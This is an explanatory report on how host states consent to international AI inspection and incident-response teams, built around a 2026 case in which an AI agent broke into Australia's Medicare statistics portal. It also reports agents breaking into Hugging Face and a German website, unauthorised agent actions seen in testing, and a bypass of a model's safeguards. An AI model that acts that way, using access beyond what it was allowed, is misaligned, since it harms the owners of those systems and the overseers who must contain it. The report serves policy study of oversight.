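# Host consent for international AI inspection and incident-response teams

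## What is host consent, and who has to give it?

Host consent is the permission a state gives for a foreign or international team to enter its territory and do official work there. In AI governance, it matters when outsiders want to check whether an AI developer is keeping to a rule or commitment, or to help contain or investigate an incident that a developer's system has caused. Most leading developers are private companies, so a team normally needs permission from both the developer and the government of the country where the developer works (the host state). The party with the strongest reason to want the visit is often a third party, the affected state, which is a country that suffers or faces harm from an incident that began elsewhere.

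An incident in Australia in 2026 shows the three roles. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. On 18 June, US time, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision) was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

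OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for cybersecurity tips, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email a day later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, 96 days after the breach.

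Australia, the affected state, held whatever traces the agent had left on an Australian server. The United States was the host state because the agent's instructions, the record of its steps, the model and the people who ran it were all at OpenAI, a company in California. Accounts still differ on whether the agent breached three other Australian websites. Information Age reported in September that Marles said the agent's contact with them appeared "entirely normal", but a later news report of OpenAI's testimony to parliament counted them among the breaches. An outside team with the agent's own records could probably have settled this quickly.

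### What Australia could compel

The Australian government had all the power it needed on its own territory. It closed the portal, moved the data, and began a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. It also ordered a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required officials to consider what AI firms should be obliged to report and share during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient.

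Australia got information from OpenAI by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament on 6 October that notifying the authorities was at their own discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. A Senate inquiry had sent written requests to the two chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear on 1 October. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, reported that neither would attend. Both companies cited the short notice. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee, which had not asked for Altman. Kwon flew in, answered questions and apologised, which was well short of a refusal. But the company chose the witness and the forum, and an Australian summons would have had no force in California.

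Criminal law offered a more formal route. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, Australian authorities can ask the US Justice Department to obtain evidence for a criminal case. Nobody seems to have used this route. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-assisted digest of press reports. Even if police had opened a case, US authorities would have had to compel the evidence under US law. A newer agreement lets Australian authorities send data orders directly to US service providers, but it bars them from targeting US persons, including companies incorporated in the US.

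The host state, by contrast, can back its requests with legal force. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September 2026 into a separate break-in by OpenAI agents, at the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. These were also requests, but a Senate committee can follow a request with a subpoena, which a US court can enforce against a company in San Francisco.

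Australia is now trying to turn its requests into duties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the government announced a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that do not allow independent checks of their models or do not report incidents quickly. The government plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. No new duty exists yet, and the review's recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). An Australian regulator could fine OpenAI for turning inspectors away and collect the fine from whatever business the company does in Australia, but no Australian statute could let it send the inspectors to San Francisco despite the refusal.

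### The territorial rule

That limit comes from international law, and the usual authority for it is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

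The court held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad, above all when the effects fall on its own territory, and it treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory. But a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of custom or a treaty allows it. Lawyers still use this distinction. Turkey could try Demons because he had sailed into a Turkish port, but Turkish police could not have gone to Marseille to fetch him. Critics have attacked the court's broad view of how far a state's laws can reach ever since, and later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea, but the rule against exercising power on another state's territory is about as settled as anything in international law.

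Under this rule, Australia may make it a crime to break into an Australian server from California, as in the Medicare case, and its computer offences already cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia. But without US consent, its officials may not search an office in California, seize a disk there or order an engineer to hand over logs. An international organisation has no police power of its own and also needs the host's consent, unless the UN Security Council has imposed the inspection by a binding decision. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

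An invitation from the developer is not always enough, because some countries object to foreign official acts on their soil even when everyone involved is willing. Switzerland's criminal code, for example, punishes anyone who performs such acts there for a foreign state without authorisation, and Swiss authorities apply this rule even when evidence is given voluntarily.

The rule is much less clear when the team works remotely. Much of what an AI team would want is data that it could read from another country. States disagree about whether one state's unauthorised access to computers in another is unlawful in itself. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three camps. France and the 55 states of the African Union hold that any such access is a violation, whatever its effects. Most Western states consider whether the access causes physical damage, loss of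 function or interference with inherently governmental functions. The third camp wants to keep its freedom to operate in foreign networks. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace exists yet, and the United States has avoided a clear position.

Kurosaki expects the strictest view to prevail, partly because governments now treat model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as national security assets, and a thief can copy weights without damaging anything. The same reasoning would apply to an uninvited inspector who quietly reads a developer's logs. On the middle view, the answer may depend on why the inspector reads them, since gathering evidence for a prosecution is a governmental function that normally belongs to the host.

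Access is easier to defend when the developer itself grants it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which binds both Australia and the United States, allows police in one member state to obtain data stored in another with the lawful and voluntary consent of whoever has authority to disclose it. This provision covers only criminal investigations, but it is a rare case in which a company's consent can replace its government's. It suggests that a remote mission might need fewer permissions than a visit.

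### What makes consent valid

The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. If a state validly consents to another state's act, the act does not wrong the consenting state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The ILC's examples include commissions of inquiry sitting on another state's territory, and an AI mission would be much like one. In 2011 the ILC adopted a matching article for international organisations.

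The host state must express its consent. The sending body (the organisation or group of states behind the mission) cannot presume it from silence or from a belief that the host would have agreed if asked. The state must consent before or during the act, and can do so in advance through a treaty. Agreement afterwards only waives the state's complaint. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can make consent void. In treaty law, coercion means threats against a state's representative or the threat or use of force against the state, so ordinary economic pressure probably does not count. A country could therefore make access to its market depend on inspection without invalidating the host's consent. But if the pressure is on a company and only the company agrees, the host state has still not consented.

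Consent must also come from someone entitled to speak for the state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can do so because of their office. Whether anyone else can depends on the subject and on the country's own arrangements, and the commission noted past disputes over whether a regional authority could consent in place of the central government. This could be a practical problem for AI, because many of the leading developers are in California but foreign relations belong to the federal government in Washington. A letter from the governor alone would be a weak basis for a team's work. The treaty that bans chemical weapons avoids some of this confusion by making every member designate a national authority to deal with the inspecting organisation, but AI has no settled equivalent.

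A host can limit its consent by purpose, place, time, people, equipment, or what the team may do with its findings. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo's earlier consent to the presence of Ugandan troops covered action against rebels near the border, but not whatever Uganda chose to do further inside the country. Inspectors are a much less serious presence than troops, but an AI team should expect its permission to be read just as narrowly. Permission to interview the engineers who ran an agent does not include permission to copy its logs, and permission to copy the logs of one run does not extend to the model weights.

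### The layers of permission

The host state's consent makes a mission lawful under international law, but it does not give the team access to the developer's premises. The developer also might not own the building where its models run. A full mission could need four permissions.

| Who must agree | What they control | How they can stop a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Visas, official acts on its territory, exports of sensitive technology | Refuse entry, or forbid the developer to share |
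| Developer | Staff, offices, models, logs, passwords | Decline, or admit the team and show it little |
| Data-centre operator | The building, the machines, network records | Keep the team away from hardware that other customers also use |
| Second state, if the computers are abroad | Entry to the site and official acts there | Refuse, whatever the first state has agreed |

The team can do only what the state, the developer and the data-centre operator all allow. If the state agrees and the developer does not, the team can enter the country but cannot examine the developer's systems, unless domestic law lets the government overrule the developer. If the developer agrees and the state does not, the developer may still have to turn the team away, as when the US blocked British testing. A reluctant data-centre operator is less of an obstacle, because the developer can usually retrieve its own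 logs remotely. However, the team then cannot check those logs against the machines that produced them.

A less familiar complication is that a second host state may also have to consent, and Australia may soon be one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from large data centres that other firms plan to build and own in Australia, and the projects are awaiting clearance. If an AI agent escaped from a training run in one of these data centres and did damage in Indonesia, Australia would be the host state for the machines, and the United States for most of the staff and records. An international team acting at Indonesia's request would need Australia's permission to examine the hardware and US permission to question the engineers in San Francisco. If either government refused, the team could complete only part of its investigation.

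A state that hosts data centres can also set conditions on the companies that use them. In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended letting companies train new models in the country only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). States that suffer the consequences but host no data centres can only ask to take part, and whether they deserve a stronger claim is disputed.

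### Kinds of team

The Australian committee also wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. This would combine inspection and incident response, which are better kept apart. Inspection means a visit to check whether someone is keeping a rule or commitment. Incident response means help to contain, investigate or recover from something that has already begun. In September the government needed incident response, because it wanted to know what the agent had done and whether the agent had reached other systems.

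Inspection and incident response raise different problems of consent. A host knows that an inspection may end in an accusation, so it has reason to bargain over the terms, and there is usually time to do so. Incident response leaves little time, but in most fields consent comes easily because the country that lets the team in is the one that wants help. After an earthquake, for example, the host state is also the affected state. In an AI incident, they can be different countries. The country that wants help may have little for a team to examine, while the evidence is in a country that has suffered no harm and whose leading company could be embarrassed. To that host, incident response looks much like an inspection.

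Teams can also be standing or non-standing. A standing team has permanent employees who are ready before any request arrives. A non-standing team forms for one mission, often from a roster of vetted experts who have other jobs but have agreed to be on call. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would assess models under the November plan, is a standing body, but it is national rather than international.

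No international team has a right of entry to AI developers. That right has to come from the states and companies concerned, so hiring permanent staff would not create it. States could agree by treaty to admit even a team that exists only as a list of names. A standing team would save time once the host had consented. In the Medicare case, Australia waited because OpenAI took four weeks to pass on what its own security staff had already written down, not because of slow staffing.

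## What access do foreign evaluators have to AI developers today?

Foreign governments mostly study AI models by testing them remotely. The developer gives the evaluator access to a model over the internet, and the evaluator measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. Nobody has to enter the host state for this, but the developer's consent is not always enough. In 2026 the US government showed that it could stop such testing.

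### Britain's voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had some of the best access of any foreign evaluator, and developers have granted all of it voluntarily. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some of them before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Wired-Gov reports that in May 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about suggestions that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release.

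Outsiders cannot easily check which companies cooperate. Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 3 model before release. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

AISI made important findings when developers cooperated. In April 2026 it published tests of an early version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August AISI's testers observed OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the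 lab. Australia learned of similar behaviour only when OpenAI sent an email.

On 1 September Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a limited group of partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations had received it. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of pre-release access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

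Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got access, "because they're American companies". Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed to Bloomberg that the request was made.

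The request may not explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. Anthropic released the model about three weeks before the first reports of the request, and those reports do not give the date of the request. The US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, which would be consistent with the policy starting before that release. But AISI got access to GPT-6 Astra in September, so either US officials had already cleared that model or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

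The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had soon dropped the request, and Reuters relayed the story to other outlets in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its access to models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He also said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

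### The home government's veto

Politico and Bloomberg described a request, not a legal order. A request can be enough because developers depend on their home government for contracts and permission to export. Anthropic was also in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, had argued over the summer that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse. Britain had no treaty to invoke, and its voluntary arrangements gave it no way to make the companies defy Washington.

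The US formally asked only for a delay. But a delay can defeat the purpose of testing before release, because the evaluator loses the chance to report a problem while the developer can still fix it quietly. A delay would be worse in incident response, because an AI agent might still be active while the host carried out its own review.

Critics drew different lessons from the episode. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would overcome a company's reluctance, but it could not lift an American ban. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that it was "unserious" for Britain to build a strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. Miles Brundage, a former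 OpenAI researcher, said AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If he is right, the United States also loses when it shuts AISI out, which may be Britain's best argument for keeping its access.

The quick reversal suggests that the veto is negotiable, at least for a close ally with a well-funded institute. A smaller country with nothing to offer in return would probably find it harder to persuade Washington.

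### The June order on foreign nationals

The US government had taken a much blunter measure on 12 June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive telling it to suspend "all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The directive applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, RUSI reports. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's account in Newsday (2026), researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had then found a way to bypass the model's safeguards so that it could find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them.

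Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had also offered the EU access to Mythos, but the directive took that access away within days.

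An order like this could stop an international inspector even if the developer wants the inspection. US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so an inspector cannot avoid the restriction by travelling to California. If Anthropic had invited a Japanese inspector to its San Francisco office in mid-June and the State Department had issued the visa, Anthropic still could not have let the inspector query Mythos 5, because another department's order would have forbidden it. A sending body therefore needs the host's consent to cover export controls explicitly.

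A team could try having only its American members work directly on the developer's systems. Its other members would then have to rely on colleagues from the host state for the most sensitive part of the inspection, and those colleagues might need a further licence to share detailed technical findings with them.

The order's quoted wording left room for other kinds of inquiry, since it covered access to two models but did not mention interviews with staff or records of what a model had already done. In a case like the Medicare breach, investigators might be able to answer most of the affected state's questions from the agent's logs. But they would need the model itself to rerun the agent and see whether it would break in again.

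### The EU's route through its market

The EU relies on its AI Act rather than on invitations. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as GPT or Claude) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The text in Osborne Clarke (2026) and the European Commission's guidance both confirm this. The territorial rule allows the EU to cover foreign companies in this way because it is regulating its own market.

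Until August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models, so it depended on developers offering access, much as Britain did. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

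Those powers began on 2 August. The Commission exercises them with its AI Office, which supervises AI companies. The Commission publishes the legal texts, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, on its website.

| Provision | What the EU can demand | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents that the Act makes developers keep, and other information needed to judge compliance | Whenever the Commission is checking compliance; it must state its purpose and set a deadline |
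| Article 92 | Access to the model for an evaluation | When information under Article 91 is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting a board of member states |
| Article 93 | Steps to comply, measures to reduce risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | When necessary and appropriate; risk-reduction measures require an evaluation that raised serious concern |

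Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access under Article 92 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a misleading answer to a request for information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for these offences, but the current text of Article 101 contains no lower ceiling for them.

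Article 92 mentions only source code, APIs (interfaces through which outside software can use a model) and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission may ask for the model weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. On paper, this is far more than a company would have to offer in a voluntary arrangement.

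The regulation sets no standard deadline for granting access; each decision has its own. The developer must comply "without undue delay" but can request an extension if it gives reasons. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the EU market while it investigates. That would protect European customers from a dangerous product, but it would not contain an uncontrolled agent already running on a server in California.

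The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint them directly from its scientific panel, a group of independent advisers. It must consider whether an expert shares owners or managers with a developer, and whether the two have had any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission decides. In voluntary testing, by contrast, a company can choose not to invite an evaluator it dislikes.

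This system has two large gaps. First, the EU can require a developer to consent, but it cannot require the US government to do so. If Washington repeated its June order, a US company could face an EU fine for withholding its model and American penalties for handing it over. The company might argue that it had not refused "intentionally or negligently", but no court has ruled on that defence.

The second gap is that the duties apply only to models on the EU market. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. A model that no European customer can obtain may fall outside Article 92, so the EU could have the least leverage over models that developers hold back because they consider them dangerous.

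Compulsion may also make companies less open. RUSI notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. An engineer can tell AISI about an embarrassing failure without worrying that AISI will fine the company, but would probably want a lawyer present before telling the Commission.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office is small for this job. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Christoph argues that the office is still significantly under-resourced, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

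The European Commission began by sending information requests in August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September it received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. It then called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

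That month the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the summer's breaches had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

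In these two cases, the Commission was still relying on the companies' accounts. Australia was in a similar position after the Medicare breach, except that a company that misleads the Commission risks a fine. To check the companies' accounts against the models, the Commission would have to conduct an evaluation under Article 92.

The EU may first have to establish that the Act applies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply to testing as such, but would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the planned case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a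 failure to assess risk during internal research. The Medicare breach began in an internal test too. If the Act does not cover internal testing, the EU's powers will not extend to many of the incidents that an outside team would most want to investigate.

### Entry to premises

The AI Act does not let EU officials enter a developer's premises outside the Union, and Article 92 does not mention physical entry. If the Commission asks for access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, the developer must provide it, and might be able to do so remotely. A visit to a Texas data centre would still need US consent.

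A 2026 amendment created a power of inspection inside the EU. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, AI Office officials can enter a company's business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it, but the court cannot question whether the inspection is needed.

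This power covers only premises "located in the Union", and it applies to particular AI systems, not to evaluations of the underlying models. These systems are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a category that seems to include ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, so an inspector could in principle go there with a court order, but the engineers and records that explain an incident may well be in San Francisco.

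The inspector might then ask an employee in Dublin to open files stored in California. The amendment lets officials examine data on any storage medium but does not specify whether this includes data in another country. The Commission could argue that it was only asking a company in Ireland to produce its own records, but the US government might see the request as an official search of American computers.

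### Chinese developers

Chinese models are in some ways easier to access, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers without asking the company or the Chinese government. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models.

US government testers at CAISI have used this route. They downloaded three DeepSeek models, ran them on their own servers, and published an evaluation in September 2025. When the testers applied a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An evaluator with the weights can also retrain the model or study its internal workings, which few American developers allow outsiders to do with their best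 models.

But this kind of access begins only once the developer has released the model. It doesn't cover stronger models the company is still testing, or those it offers only through its own service, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. It also wouldn't help much after an incident. If a Chinese company's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, Australia could have downloaded the model and watched how it behaved, but the agent's instructions and logs would still have been in China.

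Getting information from inside a Chinese developer is harder. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Italy could restrict the service at home, but this did not give its officials access to DeepSeek's records.

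A more cooperative Chinese company might still need permission from Beijing. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official Chinese approval. It is debatable whether the AI Office counts as such a body, but a cautious company would probably ask first. The law in effect gives China a veto, whereas the United States used a private request and a temporary order.

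Some foreign institutes may have undisclosed access to Chinese models before release. The lack of public reports is weak evidence either way, because governments such as Britain's do not routinely disclose what they are testing.

### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes also test models together. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea; China was not a founding member. Christoph describes the network's work as developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation.

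The network uses its joint exercises mainly to compare testing methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. A second exercise compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested AI agents. This work would help an international team, whose members would otherwise lose time arguing about how to run a test or interpret its results. But Meta had already published Llama's weights for anyone to download, so the first exercise did not test whether a host state or developer would admit such a team.

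Joint testing of unreleased models has happened on a smaller scale. In late 2024 the US and British institutes together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers had agreed to give them access, and the host government took part. This is probably the closest precedent for an international inspection with full consent, although it involved only two countries and covered the models' capabilities and safeguards rather than the companies' conduct.

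The network has no right to demand access to a model. Its members contribute whatever access they have, so if the US government decided not to share unreleased American models, the other members would be left testing models that are already public. TNW also suggests that US officials could see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If they do, they may cooperate on test methods but still refuse to share the models.

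## How far can a state consent in advance?

A state can agree to an inspection long before anyone asks for one. Britain's trouble with Washington in September shows why an evaluator might want advance consent. The US government had promised nothing about AISI's testing, so it was free to object at any time. Advance consent can also save time, which matters because a developer needs only seconds to delete the record of what a model did. In other fields, states have consented in advance in several ways, which differ mainly in how free the host remains to refuse an inspection.

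### From invitation to obligation

A host keeps the most freedom by issuing a one-off invitation, which covers a single mission and doesn't commit the host to another. In March 2018, after Russian operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury, Britain invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, to take its own samples and check the British findings. Britain was the victim as well as the host, so it had strong reasons to consent. Most foreign testing of AI models also depends on one-off invitations, but in those cases the host is letting outsiders examine one of its own companies.

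A standing invitation covers all future requests from a particular body. It is a political promise, but the host still decides whether to allow each visit. More than 120 countries have given one to the independent experts who investigate human rights for the UN. Iran gave one in 2002, then admitted none of these experts between 2005 and 2022. A state that gave one to an AI inspection body could break its promise with as little consequence, though the breach would be visible to everyone.

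A state can make a legally binding treaty commitment to admit inspectors while keeping agreed grounds for refusing or limiting a visit. The United States has such an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under an agreement in force since 2009, the US admits IAEA inspectors to civilian sites but can exclude anything of direct national security significance, and it decides what qualifies. If an AI treaty had a similar exclusion, the US could shield the developers that other states most want to inspect.

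Under treaty consent without a right of refusal, the host must admit the team whenever the sending body follows the agreed procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government accepted the other's inspectors because it could send its own. The US and China could exchange data centre inspectors in a similar way, but most affected states have no leading AI developer to open to inspection in return.

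A host cannot legally refuse a binding UN Security Council decision. Its only consent was joining the UN, whose members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. In September 2013 the Council ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site they chose. Ten years later, nearly all the Council's members were still calling on Syria to stop obstructing the OPCW, according to the United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and a year later Syria's new government reported that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites with unrestricted access, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria's legal duty had not changed, so the improvement came from the new government's willingness to cooperate.

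### Nuclear visits without an accuser

Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the IAEA check the nuclear material they declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from these checks. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that about 140 states have since brought into force. It gives inspectors "complementary access", or visits beyond the routine ones to check that a state has not left anything out of its declarations.

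The IAEA's staff can decide on the visit without an accusation from another government or a council vote, and they give the host at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Before visiting to resolve a discrepancy, they normally let the host explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

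How much a host can refuse depends on the location. The host must let inspectors into any part of a declared nuclear site. At a place it has never declared, inspectors may only take environmental samples, such as swabs and soil, and a host that is unable to admit them can offer a neighbouring location or some other means of answering their question. This compromise works because uranium particles spread and last for years. An AI team outside a locked data centre could measure heat or electricity use, but neither would show which model the machines had trained.

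### The chemical challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper, allowing any member to request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared the site, and requiring the host to permit it. The main rules are in *Article IX* of the convention and *Part X* of its verification annex, both published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

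The requesting state names the site, the rule it thinks the host has broken and the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 states) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting state and the host cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 states can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it. Lawyers call this a "red light" procedure because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council halts it.

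The host cannot easily stop the inspection, but it can slow it down. It gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country. At an undeclared site, it can dispute the boundary of the area the team wants to inspect. It must bring the team to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of arrival, and can argue about the boundary there for another 72. Access inside must begin no later than 108 hours after the team arrived. With the initial warning, a host could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors in. While they wait at the perimeter, inspectors can film the exits and check commercial vehicles, but they cannot search people or private cars leaving the site.

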